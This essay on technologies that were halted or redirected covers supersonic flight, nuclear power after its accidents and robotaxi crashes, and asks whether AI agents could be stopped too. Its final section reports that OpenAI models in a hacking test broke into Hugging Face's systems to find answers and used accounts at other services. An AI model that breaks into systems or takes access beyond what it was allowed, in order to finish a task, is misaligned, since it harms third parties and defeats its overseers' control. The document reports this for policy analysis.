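# Technologies that were halted or redirected, and whether AI agents could be

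## What it means to halt or redirect a technology

Halting a technology means stopping its development or use. A law may forbid it, the people in charge may give it up, or everyone may stop building it. Redirecting a technology means moving effort and money from one form of it to another that serves some of the same purposes. Both have happened to technologies that governments and large firms once expected to spread widely. The standard examples are supersonic airliners, nuclear power, human embryo editing and biological weapons.

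People concerned about artificial intelligence have looked to such cases for some time. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy cited the history of nuclear and biological arms control to argue for "relinquishment", or limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas took up Joy's question of whether anyone could in practice delay or give up a technology with so much money and military advantage at stake. Since then AI developers have begun to move from systems that answer questions to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. This opens the possibility of halting or replacing agents while keeping the systems that answer questions, instead of giving up AI altogether.

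### Halts, slowdowns and moratoria

In a slowdown, work continues, but later or more slowly than it otherwise would have. A moratorium is a pause, with or without an end date, that the people doing the work agree on or a government imposes. Maas distinguishes delay from restraint, defining restraint as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. Including deployment makes the definition cover many historical cases, because many stops apply to only one use in one place.

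In 1973, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special authorisation. Its stated aim was to protect the public from sonic booms, the thunder-like cracks that a supersonic aircraft's shock waves make when they reach the ground. The FAA banned the speed itself because nobody could yet monitor or control booms well and researchers could not identify an acceptable level of exposure. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, could still cross the Atlantic, and did so until 2003.

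*Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), an FAA proposal that followed a presidential order of June 2025, would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. The pressure of a boom at the surface could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Manufacturers would then have a reason to invest in aircraft that keep their booms off the ground, which would turn a halt of more than fifty years into a redirection. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the prohibition was still in force in late August, with the repeal pending and the comment period closed on 17 August.

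A technology is dominant when it is in wide use, or when governments and firms back it because they expect it to be. Some of the standard cases, such as supersonic airliners and edited embryos, never came into wide use, so they could count as dominant only under the second condition. Whether they ever were dominant is disputed.

| Technology | What stopped, and where | When | Does the stop still hold? |
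|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners | Federal money for an American airliner; civil supersonic flight over the United States | 1971 (money), 1973 (flight) | Flight ban in force in August 2026; repeal proposed |
| Nuclear power | New reactor orders in the United States; all power reactors in Italy and Germany | US orders from the late 1970s; Italy by 1990; Germany by 2023 | In part: Germany's reactors remain shut, while new American ones opened in 2023 and 2024 |
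| Editing of the human germline (changes to embryos, eggs or sperm that children inherit) | Pregnancies from edited embryos, in many countries | Laws in Europe from the 1990s; a US block since 2015 | Largely, though a scientist in China announced the birth of edited twins in 2018 |
| Biological weapons | The American offensive programme; then development and stockpiling by all parties to a treaty | 1969 (United States); treaty in force from 1975 | In law, yes; the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty for years |

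None of the four stops is complete. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg surveyed a longer list of bans, from margarine to file sharing, and concluded that none had been completely effective. He discusses this alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If the conjecture is right, every halt is only a delay. A delay can still be very valuable, because it changes the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg observes that if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, they would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed European contact in the Americas.

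Maas thinks the record of halting technologies is better than it looks, because people remember failures of arms control more easily than weapons that nobody built. Maas's examples include the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, aircraft with nuclear engines, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Observers also tend to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked and that its backers gave it up for that reason. They are sometimes right. Cost helped to end work on the nuclear aircraft, and Maas attributes only a few cases to real concern about risk, treaties or public pressure. A list of abandoned technologies therefore shows that stopping is possible, but explaining why each one was stopped requires separate evidence.

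### AI agents and non-agentic systems

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems with little or no human approval of each step. A non-agentic system answers, predicts or advises, but does not itself act in pursuit of a goal. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* illustrates the difference with a worker who has to prepare a presentation. A chatbot can advise the worker, who then prepares it, while an agent can be told to gather the information from various sources and draft the presentation.

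The line between agents and chatbots is blurred in actual products. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined the use of two OpenAI products: Codex, an agent for coding and office work, and ChatGPT, a chatbot. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex used at least one outside tool, such as a program that runs code, compared with 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT. Some of those tool calls were part of plain conversation, and some long delegated jobs needed few tools. Anyone who wanted to stop agents would have to define them by what they do and how much of it a person approves, rather than by product name or access to tools.

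Many people think agents are now unavoidable. They argue that a system that finishes a piece of work is worth more than one that explains how to do it, and that every leading developer trains its models to finish work, so any company that held back would lose its customers to the others. The pace of adoption supports this view. OpenAI's agent products passed 10 million weekly users in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). A month later, the head of Codex said that product alone had more than 20 million active users, according to *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

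Use is very uneven, though. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Organisations had still scaled chatbots more widely than any other AI tool. The gap between chatbots and agents was even wider outside the office, where Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of individual users of OpenAI's two products had used Codex in the previous 28 days. That figure dates from June, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for general office tasks, and it has probably risen.

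Among OpenAI's outside business customers, the share of active users on Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to about 17%, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Codex produced 63.3% of the output that business customers drew from the two products, and 99.8% of what OpenAI's own staff drew. OpenAI cautions that these shares overstate how often people use agents, because agents' longer tasks produce more output. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes a similar shift within one year, from mostly conversation to sessions that increasingly consist of long-running tasks. Agents are already dominant inside AI companies and are becoming so in large firms, while most private users still hold conversations.

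The stronger argument for inevitability is that AI makes money while it is still being developed. Some of the technologies that states gave up would have taken a long time to complete, with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell in the meantime, and a single institution often owned the whole effort. Others were unpopular with the public. Maas finds these features absent or weaker in AI, and sales of agents since that essay appeared support this finding.

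### A model of the developer's choice

A simple inequality helps to keep the mechanisms apart. Suppose that a developer, which may be a company, a laboratory or a state, can take an agentic path A or an alternative B. It prefers A when

V_A − C_A > V_B − C_B

where V is the value the developer expects from a path and C is the cost. Value may be revenue, prestige or military advantage. Cost includes the expense of building and running the system and also the expected penalty, which is the chance of having to pay a penalty multiplied by its size. Moving the terms around gives V_A − V_B > C_A − C_B: the developer builds agents as long as their extra value exceeds their extra cost. Those who call agents unavoidable are in effect claiming that the left side is now so large that nothing will lift the right side above it.

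A hypothetical example shows how a penalty can redirect a technology. Suppose an AI agent is worth 100 to its developer and costs 40, while a system that only gives advice is worth 60 and costs 20. The developer builds the agent, which nets 60 rather than 40. Then a new law makes developers pay for harm. If the agent has a 6% chance of causing damage of 500 and the advisory system has a 1% chance, the expected penalties are 30 and 5. The agent now nets 30 and the advisory system 35, so the developer switches. But if the developer could spend 10 on safeguards that cut the agent's risk to 2%, the expected penalty would fall to 10 and the agent would net 40, so the developer would keep it. The same law can redirect a technology or only make it safer, depending on how much it costs to reduce the risk.

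| Mechanism | Term it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | C_A up, V_A down | Repairs, delays and new safety demands add cost; customers leave |
| Public opposition | C_A up, V_A down | Protest and refused permits cause delay; buyers stay away |
| Liability (the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused) | C_A up | Expected damages and insurance |
| Norms | C_A up, V_A down | Colleagues shun the offender; the work earns no prestige |
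| Renunciation by states | V_A down | The main funder and customer no longer wants the product |
| Government rules | C_A up | Fines, licences, prison terms |
| A substitute (another technology with enough of the same benefit) | V_B up or C_B down | Users accept the alternative |

If A is no longer worth pursuing and no B is either, the developer halts. If a B is still worth pursuing, the developer redirects to it. If costs rise but A remains the best option, the developer may continue with A more slowly.

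All the terms are expectations and can be wrong, so a penalty can deter investors even if it doesn't exist. Maas recounts that investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

The terms also depend on what rivals do. If a company sells only advice while its competitors sell agents, its V_B will shrink as customers leave. Companies therefore rarely stop alone, but each would lose less if all of them stopped together, which is the case for a common rule. Sceptics reply that such a rule is hard to negotiate and harder to monitor, and Maas grants that AI lacks many of the features that made past weapons bans workable.

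### Focusing events, norms and chokepoints

A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed harm that puts a risk on the political agenda. In debates about AI, people often call it a warning shot. One example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Suddenness and visibility matter more than total damage, since many small losses spread over several years may do more harm and never reach a legislature. The public must also be able to connect the harm to the technology. In the model, a focusing event leaves the engineering unchanged and works mostly by raising the chance that voters, courts and regulators will impose penalties. Developers may react to that prospect before any rule exists. If attention fades before anyone has written a rule, the expected penalty falls again.

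A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people enforce through reputation, with or without a law behind it. Norms can easily get too much credit for restraint that has other causes. Most countries condemned or banned human cloning after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, and the restriction has held, but Sandberg attributes its success to very low demand. Biological weapons are a harder test, because some states did want them and the treaty against them has no enforcement body. Sandberg gives the taboo and broad political agreement some credit for limiting their spread, "at least for now".

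A chokepoint is a scarce, visible input or step that everyone needs and where someone can enforce a rule. Governments could still restrict the raw materials and key components of nuclear weapons after the general secrets got out. A 2006 American law restricted online gambling by stopping banks and card companies from processing the payments, while leaving the gambling itself legal. Some gamblers found ways around it, but no large industry aimed at Americans developed. The US government had no such chokepoint for encryption in the 1990s, and its export controls failed because anyone could copy the code across a border.

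Chokepoints matter because the inequality has to reverse for every developer. Most researchers and firms are easy to deter because they work in the open, need funding and fear lawsuits. But as Sandberg notes, any large group contains outliers, and one of them may value the forbidden path enough to take it whatever the penalty. A chokepoint hinders outliers too, by making a necessary input hard to get.

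## Accidents and rising costs: nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Accidents are only part of the reason nuclear reactor construction slowed, and a larger part in some countries than in others. Nuclear power is still the usual example of a technology that accidents stopped. In the common account, an accident frightens the public, regulators add safety rules, the rules make reactors slower and more expensive to build, and electricity companies stop ordering them. Each of these steps happened somewhere, but American companies had nearly stopped ordering reactors four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, and France, Japan and South Korea kept building them for many years after it.

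### American orders before 1979

The American nuclear boom began with a sales campaign. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a complete reactor at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt of generating capacity. Coal plants cost $110 to $160 per kilowatt and needed more expensive fuel. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, count 13 plants that manufacturers sold at fixed prices before General Electric withdrew its offer in June 1966. The manufacturers had to cover any overrun, and they spent far more on these plants than the electricity companies paid. Orders still rose to 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. They then dipped, rose again in the early 1970s, and collapsed.

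| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Average reported cost of reactors entering service, per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 15 | 1 | $127 |
| 1971 | 21 | 1 | $139 |
| 1972 | 38 | 5 | $217 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 | $240 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 | $329 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 | $428 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 | $560 |

Utilities cancelled another eight reactors in 1977. The costs for 1970 and 1971 are too low because they mostly reflect fixed prices rather than what the manufacturers spent. Even from 1972 to 1976, the cost per kilowatt rose more than two and a half times, far faster than prices in general.

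Montgomery and Quirk published their explanation in January 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. They attribute the cost increases before 1970 mainly to bottlenecks, as suppliers, builders and the licensing office struggled to keep up with orders. For the years after 1970, they mainly blame changes that outside parties, often environmental groups, won by intervening in licensing hearings. These included stricter safety standards and, after a 1971 court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, full environmental reviews. Competition between manufacturers also made licensing harder. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*, regulators had to review a growing number of plants with increasingly varied designs. Utilities chose some of the delays themselves because demand for electricity was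 weak and loans were hard to get.

Rules tightened, costs rose and orders fell without any famous accident. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, point out that 40% of all American reactor cancellations came before Three Mile Island. But the other 60% came afterwards, and the industry still had a great deal to lose. In July 1976 the United States had 134 reactors between permit application and final testing, more than twice the number in operation. Montgomery and Quirk thought the fall in orders might be a pause before another upswing, as often happens with heavy equipment.

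### Three accidents and five countries

On 28 March 1979 a pump failed in the cooling system of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, and a relief valve then stuck open. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, held up new operating licences for about a year and wrote new requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. Federal law capped what an operator would owe the public after an accident, so the accident affected the industry mainly through these rules and the delays they caused.

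Reactors under construction also had to meet the new requirements. In the most extreme case, the owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished building it in the 1980s, but the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant closed in 1989 without selling power commercially.

The Chernobyl accident was far worse. On 26 April 1986, in Soviet Ukraine, operators' mistakes and serious design flaws led to explosions that tore open a reactor, and its core burned in the open air for more than a week. Fallout made 3,110 square kilometres so radioactive that people had to leave, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016). *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites Finnish surveys in which support for nuclear power fell from 35% to 22%. Governments agreed to notify each other of accidents, and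 operators of Chernobyl-type reactors installed faster shutdown systems.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the cooling pumps at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted. American regulators responded by requiring plants to keep portable pumps and generators. Other countries' responses ranged from closing every reactor to continuing almost as before.

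| Country | After Chernobyl (1986) | After Fukushima (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum; the last reactors closed in 1990 | A second referendum, in June 2011, blocked a planned return |
| Germany | Utilities completed the reactors under construction by 1989 and started no more | Eight of 17 reactors closed in 2011, the last three in 2023 |
| Japan | Building continued | All reactors were offline by May 2012; lasting restarts began in 2015 under a new regulator |
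| France | Building continued | A 2015 law set out to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to half; parliament dropped the target in 2023 |

Germany and France are neighbours, and both had large nuclear industries and similar information about the danger, but they responded differently. Neither the size of an accident nor a country's distance from it determines the response. The Kennan Institute notes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory, and Ukraine itself gets more than half its electricity from reactors. France had reasons to continue that its neighbours lacked. It had little oil, gas or coal of its own, and a single state-owned utility had already committed to dozens of similar reactors.

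### From new rules to higher costs

Economists often compare reactors by "overnight cost", which is what a plant would cost if it could be built overnight, with no interest to pay. *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a 1980s study by the US Energy Information Administration, found that the full cost of a plant, including interest and adjusted for inflation, rose from about $700 per kilowatt for reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974 and 1975. About three quarters of the increase was in overnight cost, because builders used more labour, materials and equipment per kilowatt. The rest came from financing and from rising prices during construction.

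Construction also took longer, on average more than 11 years instead of about eight. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* gives 40 to 60 months for plants completed in the 1960s and more than 250 months for several later ones. But the Energy Information Administration warns against treating delay as the cause of the higher costs. Long projects were expensive largely because the same problems, such as design changes and safety alterations during construction, added time and work. Its figures also can't show how much Three Mile Island mattered, because most of the reactors begun in 1974 and 1975 were still under construction when the accident happened.

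In 2007, Koomey and Hultman published a reactor-by-reactor study of what electricity from American nuclear plants cost between 1970 and 2005. They grouped reactors by the date construction started and found that costs had been rising before the Three Mile Island accident as well as after it. They accept that the accident raised costs further, through extra requirements and through longer construction, which meant more interest, but they object to blaming it for the whole increase.

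In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus studied a much larger set of reactors and reached a different conclusion, that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power and where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, summarises the study in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. The researchers collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. American costs rose much more steeply than costs elsewhere, while costs fell steadily in South Korea, where one utility designs, builds and runs every plant. They also gave the Three Mile Island accident a larger role. About a third of the American fleet was under construction in 1979, and in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus argues that the country stopped building because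 the cost of those plants soared.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected to nearly every step. Overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of the bill for a project that takes a decade. The French figures came from an official audit that had left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. South Korea's figures came from its own utility, and no outsider had checked them. The three also complained that the data were secret, though they can now be downloaded from the institute's page. Their most damaging point is that costs rose from the 1970s on in every country in the sample except South Korea.

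Both sides think that the Three Mile Island accident raised the cost of reactors already under construction, but they disagree about whether the industry would have recovered without it. Cost data alone can't settle this, because they don't show what would have happened in the United States without the accident. Even within the United States, the damage was uneven. The second reactor at St. Lucie in Florida took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, which was competitive for a large power plant.

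Comparisons between places suggest that politics may also have affected nuclear costs and construction times. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that American states with more environmentalist politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. A general rise in building costs would have affected both. The result is only a correlation, but it fits Montgomery and Quirk's account of the hearings. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) finds that construction times grew in Western countries but stayed short and stable in East Asia, and suggests that the powers of local governments explain part of the difference.

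### How much of the increase came from safety rules

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies for lessons about AI, attributes a tenfold increase in American nuclear construction costs to safety oversight. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), the most detailed breakdown of those costs, attributes a smaller share to rules. It starts with federal accounts that divide the cost of one standard Westinghouse reactor into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, the reactor's cost rose rapidly while its design stayed the same. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase.

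They then examined the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. Its cost depends on how much material the design uses, what the material costs, and how much of it a worker can install in an hour. The main change from 1976 to 1987 was that workers installed less per hour, with steel falling by 40% and concrete by about half, including a sharp drop between 1979 and 1980. Productivity across American construction also fell, but five to six times more slowly. The timing makes this the best evidence in any of the cost studies that Three Mile Island had an effect of its own.

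The work slowed partly because, after the accident, the NRC stationed inspectors at the sites and demanded much more documentation of how builders placed concrete and tested steel. But interviews with workers also revealed ordinary bad management. Skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because tools or materials had not arrived or too many crews were working in the same space.

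Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute roughly 30% of the increase in the containment building's cost between 1976 and 2017 to direct interference from safety procedures. They attribute another 30% to research and design changes, mainly a new Westinghouse design with a much thicker steel shell, and the remaining 40% or so to declining performance on site that no rule had required.

The 30% for safety procedures is probably lower than the full cost of safety rules. Westinghouse chose the thicker shell partly so that air could cool the reactor in an emergency without human action, and a 1988 federal report attributed low morale among workers partly to constant changes to meet new requirements. The containment building is also only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost. Still, given the breakdown, repealing the rules seems unlikely to bring back 1960s prices, especially since manufacturers were selling below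 cost then.

### Why building fewer reactors kept them expensive

Most manufactured goods get cheaper as firms gain experience in making them. Engineers describe this with a power law, in which the cost C of a unit depends on x, the total amount built so far:

C = a × x^(−b)

Here a is a constant and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each time x doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b), and the learning rate is the percentage saved, 100 × (1 − 2^(−b)). A widely used guideline for new reactors assumes a learning rate of 6%. At that rate, a reactor that costs 100 at first would cost about 83 after three doublings.

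Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate a learning rate of minus 115% for 107 American reactors, meaning that the cost rose by a factor of 2.15 with each doubling of cumulative experience. At that rate, three doublings would raise it about tenfold. Even among the four standard designs that the United States built in large numbers, the first plant was the cheapest in three. The estimate means that whatever builders learned was too little to offset changes in rules, wages and plant size over the same period, not that they became less skilled.

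Some researchers think reactors did become cheaper with experience at first. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, examined seven countries and found that rapidly falling costs gave way to rapidly rising ones in the late 1960s and the 1970s. AI Impacts draws on that work to argue that regulation and opposition did lasting damage by reducing the number of plants and of small experiments with new designs. On this account, slower learning kept costs high, which kept orders low. In the terms of the developer's choice, opponents had to raise C_A, the cost of the contested path, only for a time, because the lack of orders then kept it high.

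The loop explains much better why the halt lasted than how it began. American costs were already climbing when utilities were opening more reactors than ever, so a shortage of practice can't have started the climb. Koomey and colleagues also question the early fall in costs, since it depends on small demonstration plants and on plants sold at fixed prices. But when two American utilities tried to build again in the 2010s, workers at their sites in Georgia and South Carolina installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. Eash-Gates and colleagues list gaps in skills and training among the likely reasons. The owners of the South Carolina project abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The two new reactors at Vogtle, the Georgia plant, opened years late, and by 2020 their estimated cost had already risen from $14 billion to $25 billion.

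Experience seems to lower construction costs most when the same organisation repeats the same job. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities managing their own construction had lower costs than others, and that only their costs fell with experience. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite similar savings in France when one firm built the same reactor model several times. A long halt in construction breaks up the teams that have this experience.

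### Chernobyl's effect across countries

Few economists have tried to measure what accidents did to nuclear building worldwide. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) could find only a handful of statistical studies. The most ambitious since then is the one by Makarin, Qian and Wang, which is still a preliminary draft. They follow the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant and estimate

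y = β × Post + controls + country effect + error

where y is the yearly change in a country's number of operating reactors, and Post is 1 in the years after Chernobyl and 0 before. The country effect absorbs permanent differences between countries. The coefficient β is then the average change in growth after the accident.

In the simplest version, β is −0.30, or about one reactor fewer per country every three years. It is −0.70 for the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 and close to zero for the other 19. With controls for national income or for each country's own trend, growth falls in both groups, but about four times as much in the democracies.

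Because y counts running reactors, and a reactor takes about a decade to build, fewer orders after April 1986 can't explain a drop in openings in 1987. Accident-related delays to plants that were almost finished could explain it, and *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the research, does trace the decline to longer construction delays in democracies. But so could the collapse in American orders after 1974, which was bound to reduce openings about ten years later. The estimate also includes the effects of everything else that discouraged building over the following decades, such as cheap natural gas and slower growth in demand for electricity. It is best read as a measure of how sharply building slowed after the mid-1980s, with an unknown share of the slowdown due to Chernobyl.

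The same draft has stronger evidence on how fossil fuel interests used Chernobyl to oppose nuclear power. In the US Congress, donations from fossil fuel companies had no clear link with votes against nuclear power before 1986. Afterwards, individual politicians became more likely to vote against it when they received more of this money, especially on close votes. The companies' donations also rose by about 40% relative to those of other firms in the 1986 election cycle, although that estimate is imprecise, and they jumped again after Fukushima. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to give many more speeches against nuclear power, while those sponsored by other unions did not.

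### How long the halt lasted and what it cost

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, also by AI Impacts, dates the American halt from 1978 to 2023, but notes that this runs from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another. Counting only construction starts, the gap lasted from 1978 to 2013. One reactor in Tennessee, begun in 1973, opened in 2016 after a long suspension. In 1973 the government expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s because existing reactors kept running.

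The growth of nuclear power slowed worldwide but did not stop. Makarin and colleagues count 363 operating reactors in 1985, and Ferber, in *Slow Nuclear Legacies*, gives 408 in 31 countries for 2025. According to *The Nuclear Renaissance* (2020), more than sixty were under construction soon after Fukushima, even as opposition hardened in many wealthy Western countries. The slowdown affected progress in reactor design more than the number of reactors. AI Impacts notes that even China's newest experimental types derive from reactors that American and German engineers ran in the 1960s.

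Utilities that did not build reactors mostly burned coal and gas, which cause air pollution that kills people every year. Makarin and colleagues calculate that Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through this added pollution. They multiply the 0.30 reactors lost per country each year by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 missing reactors. Using satellite measurements of air pollution near nuclear plants, they estimate that each reactor would have saved about 816,000 years of life.

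That total is almost certainly too high. The calculation relies on the same doubtful assumption that Chernobyl caused the whole slowdown. It also credits each missing reactor with the pollution saved by a whole plant, which often has several reactors. For the United States alone, it yields 141 million years of life lost, or 3.7 million a year. Even if each death took away 20 years of life, that would be about 185,000 deaths annually, whereas AI Impacts refers to thousands of lives a year in the worst-affected countries. Makarin and colleagues say that the figure should not be taken literally, and that they could not put a value on the meltdowns that may have been avoided.

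The estimate for Germany is firmer because the country closed plants that were already running. Makarin and colleagues cite work by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, who estimated that the closures after Fukushima cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Air pollution from fossil fuels made up a major part of that cost.

The slowdown also harmed safety. Public fear left utilities in democracies with few new reactors, so they kept old ones running longer. Makarin and colleagues find that after Chernobyl the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to reactors elsewhere, and older reactors have more accidents.

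### The revival of 2025 and 2026

Three Mile Island is itself part of the recovery. Its undamaged reactor ran until 2019, when it closed because it was losing money. In September 2024 its owner, Constellation, announced that it would reopen the reactor and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years to supply data centres. In August 2025 the NRC cleared the closed Palisades plant in Michigan to return to operation. Two months later Google agreed to buy power from the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which its owner hopes to restart by 2029. In January 2026 Meta made agreements to support both existing plants and new designs. Data centres run day and night, and technology companies will pay extra for steady, low-carbon power.

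Governments were changing course too. Belgium's parliament repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025. In June the World Bank ended its long refusal to finance nuclear plants, and Italy's government approved a bill that year to permit reactors again. Illinois lifted its moratorium on large reactors in January 2026. That month Tokyo Electric, the owner of the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident. Firm decisions to build have been rarer. In 2025 Ontario approved the first of four small reactors at Darlington, and Britain committed to two large ones at Sizewell.

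In the United States, President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025, requiring the NRC to decide on applications within 18 months and setting a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. A few weeks later he dismissed an NRC commissioner. Lovering, in *When Power Becomes a Liability*, worries about the effect on the agency's independence, although Lovering's own cost research is popular with advocates of more reactors. People who lose trust in the regulator may also lose trust in the plants. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) calls sustained public confidence "key to siting and building nuclear power plants", and notes that people associated Chernobyl and Fukushima with secrecy and corruption as well as radiation.

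The environmental campaigner Jonathon Porritt doubts that the revival will amount to much. In *Chernobyl + 40*, he argues that a company can order and install solar panels within months, while a reactor takes eight years on average and produces more expensive power. The American restarts do not refute this, because they reuse plants that an earlier generation paid for. The biggest change since 2024 has been in the value of the electricity. Nobody has yet shown that American companies can build a new large reactor cheaply, and until someone does, the revival depends on customers willing to pay for an expensive one.

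## Accidents caused by AI agents and other autonomous machines

Accidents have ended some self-driving car programmes, but development of self-driving cars has continued. The most widely noticed accident involving AI agents so far happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Companies and officials reacted more strongly than they had to earlier incidents, but mostly by tightening limits on agents rather than abandoning them.

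### Self-driving cars after Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, in part because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and Uber kept its self-driving cars off all public roads for about nine months. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to a smaller rival, Aurora.

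The governor's order applied only to Uber. Later that year, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, began a paid taxi service in the same group of Phoenix suburbs.

The second case began on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise took its whole fleet off the road, its chief executive resigned, and the company later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding robotaxis, on which it had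 spent more than $10 billion.

It's hard to say how much of this the accident caused. General Motors blamed growing competition and the time and money a taxi business would need, and Cruise had been losing billions of dollars a year. But the competition had grown partly because Cruise spent months without permission to carry passengers while Waymo expanded. General Motors redirected the work from autonomy to driver assistance, in which a person stays responsible for the car. This change was limited to one firm, and by October 2025 the company was promising a car for 2028 that would let drivers take their eyes off the road.

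Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas by February 2026. It had just raised $16 billion and was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of the year.

Arizona and California each punished one operator, and neither made it more expensive for competitors to deploy more cars. In the developer's choice, C_A rose steeply for Uber and Cruise and hardly at all for Waymo, while V_A probably rose for Waymo because it had one fewer rival. Faults that affect a whole fleet are also fairly cheap to fix. When Waymo's cars kept driving past stopped school buses in 2025, the company carried out its recall by updating the software, an option reactor owners did not have after Three Mile Island.

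### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced in *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. The agents had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It did not know whose agents they were.

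Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that they were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. During the test, the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had also used four accounts at other online services, and that it had deactivated the prototype and blocked researchers from using it.

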